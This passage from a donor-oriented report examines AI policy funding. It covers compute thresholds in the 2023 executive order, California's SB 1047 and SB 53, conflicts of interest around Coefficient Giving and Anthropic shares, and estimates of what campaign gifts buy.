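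Compute thresholds are appealing because a company can estimate how much compute a model will use before training begins, so regulators do not have to wait until someone discovers what the model can do. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, and better methods let developers build more capable models with the same number of operations.

RAND helped with this part of the order. Matheny acknowledged days before the signing that RAND assisted with the drafting. The fullest public account comes from a hostile source, a letter from Senator Ted Cruz to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. The letter cites Politico's reporting that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting rules. A RAND spokesperson described the help more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

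Cruz's other evidence is weaker. He points out in the letter that the order adopted all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a RAND centre director, made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. But Alstott made them only six weeks before the order was signed, and the White House had announced in July that it was preparing one. He may have been recommending ideas that were already in the draft, perhaps because RAND had helped to put them there.

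The idea did not come only from RAND. In July 2023 *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper led by Markus Anderljung of GovAI, had used 10²⁶ operations as an example of a possible threshold. Its many co-authors included staff at think tanks and AI companies. Buchanan, by then the White House's special adviser on AI, also worked on the order. Open Philanthropy had funded GovAI, CSET and RAND, which makes it more likely that its grants as a whole affected the order, though less likely that any single grant was essential.

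The timing of the grants also limits how much they could have contributed to the order. The $10.5 million gift to RAND arrived in the same month as the order, too late to have paid for much of the drafting. The $5.5 million from April could have helped, though Matheny had assigned it to training and research. The White House would probably have demanded some reporting without these groups, since leading companies had already made voluntary safety promises that summer. The funded experts probably made the rule more precise and got it written sooner.

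An executive order is not legislation, so helping to draft one doesn't count towards a charity's lobbying limit. But an order is also easy to undo, and President Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The federal approach that replaced it in 2026 uses a different test. According to Horizon, the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models" with the help of a classified benchmark of their ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. Developers can then voluntarily share those models with the government before release. The compute threshold lasted longer in the states.

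### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In California, an outside group can officially sponsor a bill, which usually means it helps develop the text and campaigns for the bill. Three groups sponsored SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024: the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, the youth-led group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic policy.

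The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued a company whose model caused a catastrophe. After industry objections, Wiener dropped a proposed regulator and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue companies before their models had caused any harm. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

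Newsom objected to the compute threshold itself, saying that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. Big technology companies and investors had also lobbied hard against the bill, so it is impossible to tell how much a better definition would have helped.

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he also asked a group of experts to study the subject. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a large think tank. The group's June 2025 report recommended more openness from AI companies, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener put those ideas into a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

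| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | Encode, Economic Security California Action, Secure AI Project |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100M in training cost | Over 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties for companies with revenue above $500M |
| Safety plans | Required, with outside audits | Required and public, with no outside audits |
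| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Penalties | Could rise with the cost of training the model | Up to $1M per violation |
| Outcome | Vetoed in 2024 | Signed in 2025 |

The sponsors can take more credit for SB 53 than RAND can for the executive order. Their role was public, two of the three worked on both bills, and a legislator's staff would struggle to run this kind of campaign alone. SB 1047 failed but still helped SB 53, because the veto led to the expert report that gave Newsom a version he could accept. A donor who concluded in late 2024 that SB 1047 had achieved nothing would have been wrong.

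Others deserve a large share of the credit. Wiener chose to spend two years on the issue, and the expert group gave the second bill a respectable source outside the safety movement. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and several leading companies already published safety plans much like the ones it requires. Because they did, the law's counterfactual impact is also limited, and its main effect may be to stop them from quietly giving up the practice. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, and Congress could still override both laws.

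All this campaigning was lobbying, so a donor could support it most freely through a 501(c)(4) such as the Center for AI Safety's.

### Evidence from other fields

Nobody has run an experiment on AI policy grants. The closest evidence comes from work on mayors and judges.

In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini ran experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations and changed their beliefs when they heard them. In another, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

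That is a large effect for a short briefing, and random assignment makes it credible. But reminder letters are cheap, a mayor can order them without a vote, and no industry lobbies against them. Donors should expect less from briefings on AI bills, which cost more to implement, need a legislative vote and face industry lobbying.

*Ideas Have Consequences* (2022), by Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu, examines the effects of a two-week economics course for federal judges. The legal scholar Henry Manne ran the course with money from companies and conservative foundations, and almost half of all federal judges attended it between 1976 and 1999. The paper compares judges' decisions before and after the course with those of judges who had not attended. After the course, judges used more economic language, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and favoured weaker enforcement of antitrust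 law.

This is encouraging for funders of training, with two reservations. The judges chose to attend, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. They also had lifetime appointments and decided cases themselves, whereas a fellow in Congress advises a member who can ignore the advice or lose the next election. The course also had the odd side effect of making judges give longer criminal sentences, so donors who fund such training may change officials' thinking on subjects they did not intend to influence.

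The same movement benefited from patient funding. *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), by the political scientist Steven Teles, draws on interviews and internal documents to describe the John M. Olin Foundation's support for "law and economics". The foundation paid for programmes at leading law schools, where future judges and officials would meet the ideas as respectable scholarship. It kept giving for many years, even though the results were hard to measure. Earlier conservative law firms had done worse, partly because they depended on business donors with narrow local interests.

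Teles's account supports making long, flexible grants to strong academics. It cannot show how much difference Olin's money made, since law and economics already had brilliant advocates at the University of Chicago. The timescale is also a problem for AI donors, because Olin could wait twenty years for students to become judges, whereas Coefficient thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years.

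### Large institutions and small specialists

A donor funding AI policy work must choose between a famous institution and a small group that works almost entirely on AI governance.

| | Large institution | Small specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Comes with the name | Rests on a few experts |
| Access | Former officials and existing government work | Good in some offices, absent in others |
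| Room for money | Tens of millions of dollars | Often a few million a year at first |
| Speed | Often slow, with layers of review | Can comment on a draft in days |
| Overhead | The institution may take a share of the grant | Must pay for its own accounts, lawyers and managers |
| Control of the agenda | AI competes with other subjects | AI is the whole job, but one donor may dominate |

RAND is a partial exception on speed. Its technology policy work went from a first gift in April 2023 to Senate testimony and White House drafts by the autumn, because RAND's head wanted the work done and controlled the money. Without a leader like that, a grant to a large organisation may end up funding its ordinary work instead.

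A think tank at a famous university can still depend on one funder. Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of the money for Georgetown's CSET in the center's first years, according to the Washington Examiner. A small think tank with five donors may be freer to choose its subjects.

The $1 million cap in the lobbying formula also leaves large charities little room to lobby for a bill. They are best suited to advising agencies, answering requests from Congress and producing research that both parties will accept. Small groups are usually the better choice for supporting a bill under active consideration, particularly if they have an affiliated 501(c)(4).

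Coefficient has supported both kinds, but with some caution about new ones. In its call for proposals, it preferred researchers at established institutions and discouraged new organisations with broad aims. Watney's team is now keener to start new organisations. The two positions are compatible if the new groups begin with a narrow job, such as drafting rules for one agency, and expand only after they have done it well.

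### Questions to ask before making a grant

- Who could use this work, and when will they decide? A good answer names an office or a committee and a date. "Policymakers" is too vague.
- Which step is weakest? If ten reports already recommend the same rule, another will add little, and the money may do more for someone who can turn the rule into a bill.
- Who would pay if you did not? A group that Coefficient is about to renew needs a new donor less than one that has no grantmaker's attention.
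- Which two or three people does the plan depend on, and what happens if they leave for government? That may be a success for the cause and a serious problem for the organisation.
- Could the policy do harm if it passed? Ask the applicant for the best argument against it. Someone who cannot give one has probably not talked to opponents.
- Would the result survive an election? An executive order can be quick to win, but a statute is harder to repeal.
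- What may the recipient legally do with the money, and how much goes to overhead? A research grant to a charity will not pay for a campaign in Sacramento.
- What would persuade you not to renew? Agree on this before the first payment, and allow for cases like SB 1047, where the useful result came a year after the defeat.

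## Donor influence and conflicts of interest

Critics of AI policy funding make three complaints. The first is that Coefficient Giving funds so much of the work that its grantees may be afraid to disagree with it. The second is that some donors own shares in the companies that the policies would regulate. The third is that private wealth should not shape the law at all, whatever the donor's motives. A remedy for one complaint may not address the others. For example, recruiting more billionaire donors would make policy organisations less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but it would not resolve the third complaint.

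### One funder and many grantees

Criticism of donor influence on AI policy reached a wide audience in October 2023, when Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Bordelon that the fellows' network would draw Congress towards distant catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, which would suit the leading AI companies. A week later, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several well-funded AI think tanks that had opened in the city within months. Most had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which causes do the most good per dollar.

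The New American, a conservative magazine, cited Politico's findings as a sign that companies were stoking fear of AI to get profitable rules. That went beyond Bordelon's reporting, which documented who paid the fellows and where they worked but did not show that any of them had changed a bill for a donor's benefit.

Horizon says it takes no stance on policy and that the host offices choose and supervise their fellows. That is a reasonable answer, though an office can choose only among the people Horizon has selected and trained. Good Ventures supplied about two-fifths of Horizon's money between 2022 and 2024, and other donors supplied the rest. Congress has few technical experts of its own, so it accepts help paid for by outside funders, including AI companies. In December 2023 Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices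 through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

Coefficient has admitted to holding "a concentrated share" of the philanthropic money for AI safety and has asked other donors to "correct our blind spots", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so in practice a fairly small group of Coefficient grantmakers decides which organisations get the money.

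A dominant funder can influence a think tank without threatening anyone. A director whose think tank gets 80 per cent of its budget from one source will hesitate to criticise that source's favourite policy. Influence through the choice of grantees is harder to detect. If grantmakers support people whose judgement they trust, they will tend to support people who agree with them, and the field can converge on one view even though everyone in it speaks freely. Transformer makes the related point that many groups that monitor AI companies employ people who share a worldview with Anthropic's staff.

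The best-known case of alleged donor pressure in technology policy involves New America, a Washington think tank. Google and its former chief executive Eric Schmidt, who now funds AI safety research through Schmidt Sciences, had given it more than $21 million. In June 2017 Barry Lynn, who ran its programme on monopolies, published a statement praising the European Union's fine against Google. The New York Times reported that Schmidt complained and that New America's president soon told Lynn's team to leave. New America denied that Google had influenced the decision and blamed Lynn's conduct towards colleagues. Outsiders could not tell which account was right, and that uncertainty alone damaged the think tank.

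Some evidence suggests that Coefficient's grantees can be more independent than this. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, the news site whose questions led Anthropic to disclose the restriction on its gift to Public First Action. Transformer has also criticised AI safety groups for hiding their donors. It printed the accusation by Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, that Coefficient refuses to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". PauseAI wants to stop the development of more powerful AI. Coefficient may simply think that a pause is unrealistic or that other groups would use the money better, and its list of grants is not enough to determine which explanation is true.

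### Donors with shares in AI companies

Elmore's accusation refers to a real financial tie. Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, according to Forbes. He made the investment himself, although people often describe the holding as Good Ventures' own. In early 2025, he and Cari Tuna moved the stake into a non-profit. Tuna said they did this so that they could put any large return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The couple have not named the non-profit, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). They own no part of OpenAI, although their foundation gave OpenAI's non-profit $30 million in 2017.

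Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million, but that figure is now badly out of date. Anthropic announced a valuation of $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September. According to *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Ortutay, 2026), it went public in November 2026 at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. At the offering price, the same shares would have been worth about $4 billion if Forbes's estimate reflected the September valuation, or about $12 billion if it reflected the March one. Both figures assume that the non-profit has sold nothing, and they are somewhat too high because Anthropic has issued new shares since.

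The stake's growth weakens a common defence of the couple, that it is a trivial part of their wealth. The stake was once worth $500 million, about 2 per cent of the roughly $21 billion that Moskovitz and the foundation held, but it is now a major asset worth several billion dollars.

Moving the shares to a non-profit prevents the couple from profiting personally, which was the most serious form of the conflict. A weaker conflict remains if they still guide the non-profit's giving, because a higher Anthropic share price gives them more to give away. Outsiders cannot check who controls the non-profit, when it plans to sell the shares or whether it funds policy groups. An immediate sale in 2025 would have ended the conflict but cost the couple's causes billions of dollars, so a donor in their position has a respectable reason to keep the shares.

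The stake gives them little power over Anthropic. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters through a special share, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. Three other foundations bought Anthropic shares without any special agreement and hope to raise concerns as investors, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. They may get meetings, but they can't outvote the founders. The greater risk is that Anthropic's financial performance will influence the foundations.

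Fortune (2025) reported that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. He led the 2026 revision of Anthropic's safety policy and has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. Critics see this as motivated reasoning. But Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety by 2015, six years before Anthropic existed, so it cannot have entered the field to help the company.

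### Grants that depend on share prices

Most of Coefficient's money still comes from Facebook shares, but much of the field's future money will probably come from AI shares. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity. Transformer estimated that this pledge was worth $37.8 billion in March 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. At the offering price in November, the same pledge was worth $112 billion, according to Pollard. Anthropic also matches employees' gifts of equity and plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the offering price, into a public benefit fund.

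Little of this money has arrived, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. A good deal of it will go to global health, animal welfare and other causes. But policy organisations may already be wary of offending people they hope will fund them next year.

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, illustrates how this could happen. It received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, and in July 2026 OpenAI asked it to analyse a break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. If Redwood's next investigation led to a costly new rule and AI shares fell by a third, donors who hold those shares would have a third less in those shares to give to groups like Redwood.

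Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, denies that his organisation serves one company. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He added that Coefficient lacks the personal stakes that others have in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. This is fair, since Coefficient mostly spends a Facebook fortune, but it will be less convincing if Anthropic's employees become its main donors. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much they would give. The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict, because its wealth is a large stake in OpenAI.

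### The accusation of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules in their own favor, often by making it harder for others to compete. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state bills. Fortune (2025) reported that Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, attacked an "AI safety industrial complex" that he said was using California to make law for the whole country.

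After OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a co-sponsor of California's SB 53, and other non-profits, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas by asking who was funding these groups and whether they were working together. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that safety groups called the accusations an attempt to intimidate them. A powerful company can have a legitimate question about a critic's donors and still frighten a small non-profit by asking through lawyers.

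The economic theory behind Sacks's charge is sound. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that brings in $10 million. Large companies can therefore gain from strict rules that apply to everyone.

SB 53 poorly fits the theory that large AI companies support regulation to burden smaller rivals. Anthropic endorsed it, but the law's main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, which include Anthropic but not start-ups. For those companies, a compliance cost of $5 million would be at most 1 per cent of revenue. Anthropic still benefits, because it already published safety plans and the law makes its large rivals do the same. Its support for limits on selling advanced chips to China is harder to judge, because the limits may well make the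 world safer but certainly hurt some of its competitors. Donors can learn more about Anthropic's motives from its position on rules that would cost it money and help its rivals.

Anthropic's political giving since 2025 has strengthened the suspicion. The company has given Public First Action $40 million, on terms that keep the money out of campaigns. Its chief executive's $1 million gift to a super PAC drew press coverage, including *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). By March 2026, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four candidates, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener.

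In September 2026 the Washington Examiner published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), which reported that non-profits warning about AI have backing from the company's allies. An "ally" could be a shareholder, a former employee or someone who merely agrees with Anthropic about the risks, and only the shareholder stands to make money.

The Washington Examiner had earlier looked at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer and pays for reporters at other news organisations. Tarbell replied that its funders have no editorial control, according to the article, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Whether donors influence coverage matters more as Tarbell grows. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that the center has promised to spend that amount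 on AI journalism by the end of 2027.

Some attacks on these donors use misleading numbers. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, from a conservative advocacy group, claims that Coefficient is at the centre of a network that "launder[s] donor intent" through talk of safety. The New York Post, as quoted in the blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, divided the total into $5.9 billion already spent and $37.8 billion pledged. The second figure matches Transformer's March estimate of what Anthropic's co-founders would give to all causes. About 86 per cent of the total had therefore not yet been donated, and much of it may go to causes other than AI, such as malaria nets. The Post also quoted the head of Build American AI, a non-profit funded by Leading the Future, whose own donors have an interest in AI policy.

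### Private money and public law

In *Just Giving* (2018), the political philosopher Rob Reich argues that large-scale philanthropy is a form of power, which a democracy should examine before it expresses gratitude. A company that serves people badly loses customers, and an unpopular legislator can lose an election, but a foundation that makes a bad decision faces neither check.

Taxpayers share the cost of donations, since the government loses the 35 cents in tax that a wealthy donor saves on each dollar given. A household in the 12 per cent tax bracket saves only 12 cents. The law therefore gives the largest subsidy to the causes that rich donors support.

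Reich thinks foundations can justify themselves by paying for long, risky experiments that markets and elected governments neglect, and by leaving the public to decide whether to adopt the results. A research centre that studies how to test AI models fits this defence well, but advertising to elect a particular member of Congress does not. That advertising does at least get no tax subsidy.

Berger told Smith that philanthropy should support causes with a strong ethical case that most voters would not back and no market would serve. That argument is persuasive for shrimp welfare research but awkward for legislation, which is supposed to win majority support. AI donors can point to a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety even if they slowed development, though this does not show that the public supports a donor's preferred bill.

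The Campaign Legal Center, which works for stricter campaign finance laws, argued in September 2026 that the AI industry's political spending drowns out ordinary people. It counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark-money groups before the midterms, and compared the effort to the cryptocurrency industry's earlier heavy spending on elections to avoid strict regulation. It also cited a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent opposed building AI data centres in their area. The center wants fuller disclosure, better enforcement of the rule that outside groups must act independently of candidates, and eventually an end to unlimited election spending.

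The $180 million is a good measure of the industry's interest in politics, but it doesn't show how much influence the industry has over any one law. The center counts Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future as one industry, though they have been funding opposite sides, so some of their spending will have cancelled out. But the two sides share some interests. Neither is likely to back a candidate who wants to shut down the leading AI companies, so a contest between them can still narrow the choices that voters hear about.

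The usual reply is that a donor who declines to spend leaves elections to the industry. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave Leading the Future $75 million, and they would not have withdrawn it if safety donors had stayed out. This is a good tactical argument, but it has no limit, because each side can use the other's last gift to justify a larger one. It also doesn't answer Reich, who objects to the system in which both sides operate. Donors who accept his argument but don't want to be the only ones to stop spending could spend under the present rules while supporting reforms that would bind everyone. Disclosure is the easier reform, since Congress could require it by statute, whereas limits on independent spending would require a Supreme Court reversal or a constitutional amendment.

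### Does funding change what non-profits say?

The best evidence comes from corporate foundations. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini, Raymond Fisman and Francesco Trebbi found that when a member of Congress joined a committee that mattered to a large American company, the company's foundation gave more to charities in that member's district. Corporate PAC donations follow the same pattern. Bertrand and colleagues estimated that 6.3 per cent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, which is 2.5 times the companies' PAC contributions and about 35 per cent of what they spent on federal lobbying.

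That study is about how companies choose which non-profits to fund. *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), by the same four economists and Brad Hackinen, examines what non-profits do after they receive the money. It matches foundation grants to the public comments that companies and non-profits sent to federal agencies about proposed regulations between 2003 and 2016. Shortly after a company's foundation gave to a non-profit, the non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely than other non-profits' comments did. When a company's recent grantees had commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule more closely resembled the company's own comment.

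The evidence is observational, so companies may be giving to groups that were about to agree with them anyway. A grant could also pay for a comment that the non-profit already wanted to write. Even then, an official who reads the company's comment and the non-profit's may mistake them for independent opinions. The findings apply most directly to money from AI companies and their foundations. Coefficient has no product to sell, so the effect should be weaker there, but nobody has run the same analysis on its grantees.

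### Protecting independence

Disclosure is the easiest protection against conflicts of interest. Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* describes groups that found out only later that OpenAI had paid for their work. They looked like the company's agents even though they had acted in good faith. A hidden funder can also taint a sincere campaign. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that some of President Trump's allies suspect Humans First, a conservative group that wants government checks on powerful models, of being a front for wealthy interests because effective altruists had a role in its origins.

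Disclosure reduces donors' privacy, gives critics a list of targets, and can draw more criticism to the more open side than to the secretive one. Leading the Future's super PAC discloses more than its opponents, as Transformer acknowledges. It names all its donors, while much of the money on the safety side passes through a 501(c)(4) that does not. However, Leading the Future's own non-profit, Build American AI, almost certainly has undisclosed donors as well.

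Organisations can also refuse some gifts. Their rules vary a good deal, according to what Transformer found in March 2026:

| Organisation | Rule on money from AI companies and their staff |
|---|---|
| METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities | Refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
| Tarbell | Refuses money from leading developers and their employees |
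| Epoch AI | Accepts money from large AI companies |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | No published policy on gifts from employees of leading developers |

A strict rule against donations from AI company employees costs an organisation money, perhaps a great deal once Anthropic's employees can sell their shares. It is also easy to get around by accident. Tarbell would turn down a cheque from an Anthropic engineer, but the money could still reach it through a pooled fund unless the fund tracks its sources.

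A think tank with several funders can more easily survive a disagreement with one of them. If it has a $5 million budget and gets $4 million from one donor, losing that donor will probably close it. If no donor gives more than $1 million, it can lose one and continue with some cuts. Having more funders takes more time, because each requires its own application and reports. The funders' money also needs to come from separate sources. Grants from Coefficient and Lightcone Commons may both contain Moskovitz's money, and gifts from ten Anthropic employees would all shrink if the company's share price fell.

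Multi-year, unrestricted grants help protect a group's independence even when it has only one funder. A group with three years of money can publish a report in the first year that its donor dislikes without worrying about next month's salaries. However, the donor gives up the chance to correct a mistake. If a group with a three-year, $6 million grant turns out to do poor work in the first year, the donor is still committed to the remaining $4 million. A donor could reduce that risk by allowing early termination for fraud or a collapse in staffing, but never for a disagreement about policy.

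The grant agreement should say that the donor will not review findings before publication. Donors who know the subject may catch errors, but a grantee can get the same help from outside reviewers who control none of its budget. If the grantee wants the donor to check a fact, it can send only the relevant passage.

A group's loss of independence from its donors is usually hard to notice. Staff learn which subjects to avoid, or a draft critical of a funder goes through six rounds of review while a favorable one goes through two. A director who cannot name one important disagreement with the main funder has probably not looked for any, though in rare cases there may be none. One useful test is to compare how a group reacts when Anthropic and OpenAI do the same thing, such as weakening a safety commitment. If it publishes a report about one company and asks for a private meeting with the other,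 donors should find out who funds the group.

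## Estimating what a campaign gift buys

A campaign gift changes policy only if the money turns a loss into a win and the winner then changes a decision that would otherwise have gone the other way. Donors can estimate its value by multiplying the chances:

**value of a gift = rise in the chance of winning × chance that the legislator changes a policy outcome × value of that outcome − side effects**

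Economists use a similar formula to explain how political committees behave. *The Equilibrium Effects of Campaign Finance Deregulation on US Elections* (Cox, 2024) assumes that a committee chooses its spending to maximize the chance of winning times the value it puts on a win, minus the cost of raising the money.

How much a gift raises a campaign's chance of winning depends on how many votes the money moves and how likely those votes are to decide the race. Researchers have studied the effect of money on votes for decades, but good estimates still differ by a factor of about seven.

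Donors estimating the chance that a legislator changes an outcome have to compare the candidate with whoever would otherwise hold the seat. If both would vote for the same AI bill, electing the better one may change very little. Nobody has good data on this probability, and a careful guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

A law has the same value whether a legislator or a think tank brings it about, so donors can ignore that value when comparing the two routes. They still have to consider it before funding either, because the law might do harm.

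Side effects are counted after the multiplication because donors incur them even if their candidate loses. An opponent who wins may resent the donors. The gift is also publicly recorded, which could count against a donor who later applies for a government policy job.

### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a forecast shows two House candidates tied, with a standard deviation of 8 points, so the final margin should fall within 8 points of a tie about two-thirds of the time. Suppose also that $1 million moves the margin by half a point.

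The money changes the result only if the candidate would otherwise have lost by less than half a point. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the margin falls within any one-point range near a tie is about 0.4 ÷ 8, or 5 per cent. The chance of losing by less than half a point is therefore 2.5 per cent, so the gift raises the candidate's chance of winning from 50 to 52.5 per cent. Donors who did the same in 40 such races would spend $40 million and expect to gain one seat.

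That price depends heavily on how close the race is and how much the candidate's side has already spent. The table below assumes $4 million of earlier spending unless it lists another figure. Like many studies, it also assumes that spending has a logarithmic effect, so each doubling of the total moves the margin by the same amount.

| Race | Shift in margin from $1 million | Rise in chance of winning | Cost per expected seat |
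|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 0.5 points | 2.5 points | $40M |
| Candidate 8 points behind | 0.5 points | 1.6 points | $64M |
| Candidate 16 points behind | 0.5 points | 0.4 points | $280M |
| Tied, $1M already spent | 1.6 points | 7.7 points | $13M |
| Tied, $10M already spent | 0.2 points | 1.1 points | $94M |

Close races are usually expensive. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank, the candidates for a safe House seat spend about $500,000 between them on average, while those in a toss-up spend over $2.5 million. Outside groups also concentrate their spending on toss-ups. A gift therefore buys the most in a close race that other donors have overlooked.

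Waiting makes close races easier to find. If a late poll still shows a tie and cuts the standard deviation to 4 points, the same half-point shift raises the chance of winning by 5 percentage points. But a campaign can do less with money that arrives in the last week, when it is too late to hire organisers or test a message.

### How many votes money moves

Simply comparing spending with votes is misleading because donors react to the race. They give to candidates who already look likely to win, which makes money look powerful. They also give to help incumbents in trouble, which makes incumbents' spending look useless or even harmful.

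Levitt (1994) addressed this problem in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* by studying House races in which the same two candidates met more than once. A candidate's charm and competence change little between contests, so they cannot explain a change in the vote. Levitt's estimate of the effect of challengers' spending was about a tenth of earlier estimates. The method is imperfect because a challenger may raise more the second time if the race looks more winnable, and losers who run again are not typical candidates.

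Gerber (1998), in *Estimating the Effect of Campaign Spending on Senate Election Outcomes*, looked for factors, such as personal wealth, that affect how much candidates can spend but not how much voters like them. Gerber estimated that incumbents' and challengers' spending was about equally effective, and that the average Senate incumbent's spending advantage raised the incumbent's vote share by 6 per cent, enough to decide many races. The method's weakness is that rich candidates may have advantages besides money.

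Milyo (2013), in *Campaign Spending and Electoral Competition*, applied these results and those of a 2009 study by Thomas Stratmann to the 76 closest House races of 2012. Stratmann's study compared races within the same districts and adjusted for local advertising prices. The table shows Milyo's figures for an extra $1 million in a race with no incumbent. The last two columns apply them to the tied race in the worked example. The margin changes by twice as much as the candidate's vote share because the opponent loses the share that the candidate gains.

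| Study | Gain in vote share | Shift in margin | Rise in chance of winning | Cost per expected seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levitt | 0.15 points | 0.3 points | 1.5 points | $67M |
| Stratmann | 0.60 points | 1.2 points | 5.9 points | $17M |
| Gerber | 1.12 points | 2.2 points | 11.0 points | $9M |

The half-point shift in the worked example is therefore a cautious choice, though Levitt's figure is lower. Milyo reports that Levitt's estimates are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The table uses 2012 dollars, when $1 million bought about as much as $1.4 million does now, and campaigns have become more expensive since. Milyo also had to assume that outside groups' spending is as effective as the candidates' own, which is doubtful.

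Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen (2016), in *How Money Drives US Congressional Elections*, found that the relationship between money and votes in congressional races from 1980 to 2014 was nearly linear, and they dispute the idea of diminishing returns. If money causes that pattern, the tenth million dollars does as much as the first, and donors need not avoid expensive races. They try to correct for popular candidates attracting more money, but the correction relies on a complicated statistical model and is harder to check than a comparison of rematches.

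Research on television advertising also finds small effects. The political scientists John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw examined more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. Their strictest test compared neighbouring counties in the same state but different television markets, where similar voters saw different numbers of political advertisements. An advantage of 100 airings in the last two months added about 0.02 points to a presidential candidate's vote share and 0.08 to 0.09 points to a House candidate's. "The effects of advertising are small and go away quickly," Vavreck told The New Republic, though she added that they can matter in a close race.

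They estimate that an extra vote costs about $200 in a Senate race and $125 in a race for governor. A $2 million advantage would thus gain a Senate candidate about 10,000 votes, more than the margin in a few recent contests. They found little sign of diminishing returns except at very high levels of advertising. But the two sides usually match each other's advertising, so a large advantage is hard to get.

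The most discouraging evidence comes from Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), which combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. In most of these, campaigns randomly chose which voters to contact by post, by telephone or on the doorstep, and researchers compared those voters with the rest. Contact in the last two months before a general election had an average effect of about zero. The best estimate was that it persuaded one voter in 800, and the most optimistic estimate was one in 175.

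Contacting voters many months before election day often changed their minds, but the effect usually faded before they voted. In Ohio in 2016, canvassing in late August increased support for the Democratic Senate candidate, but the gain had disappeared by the election. A donor who sees an impressive poll result from a spring advertising campaign therefore has reason to ask for a second poll in October.

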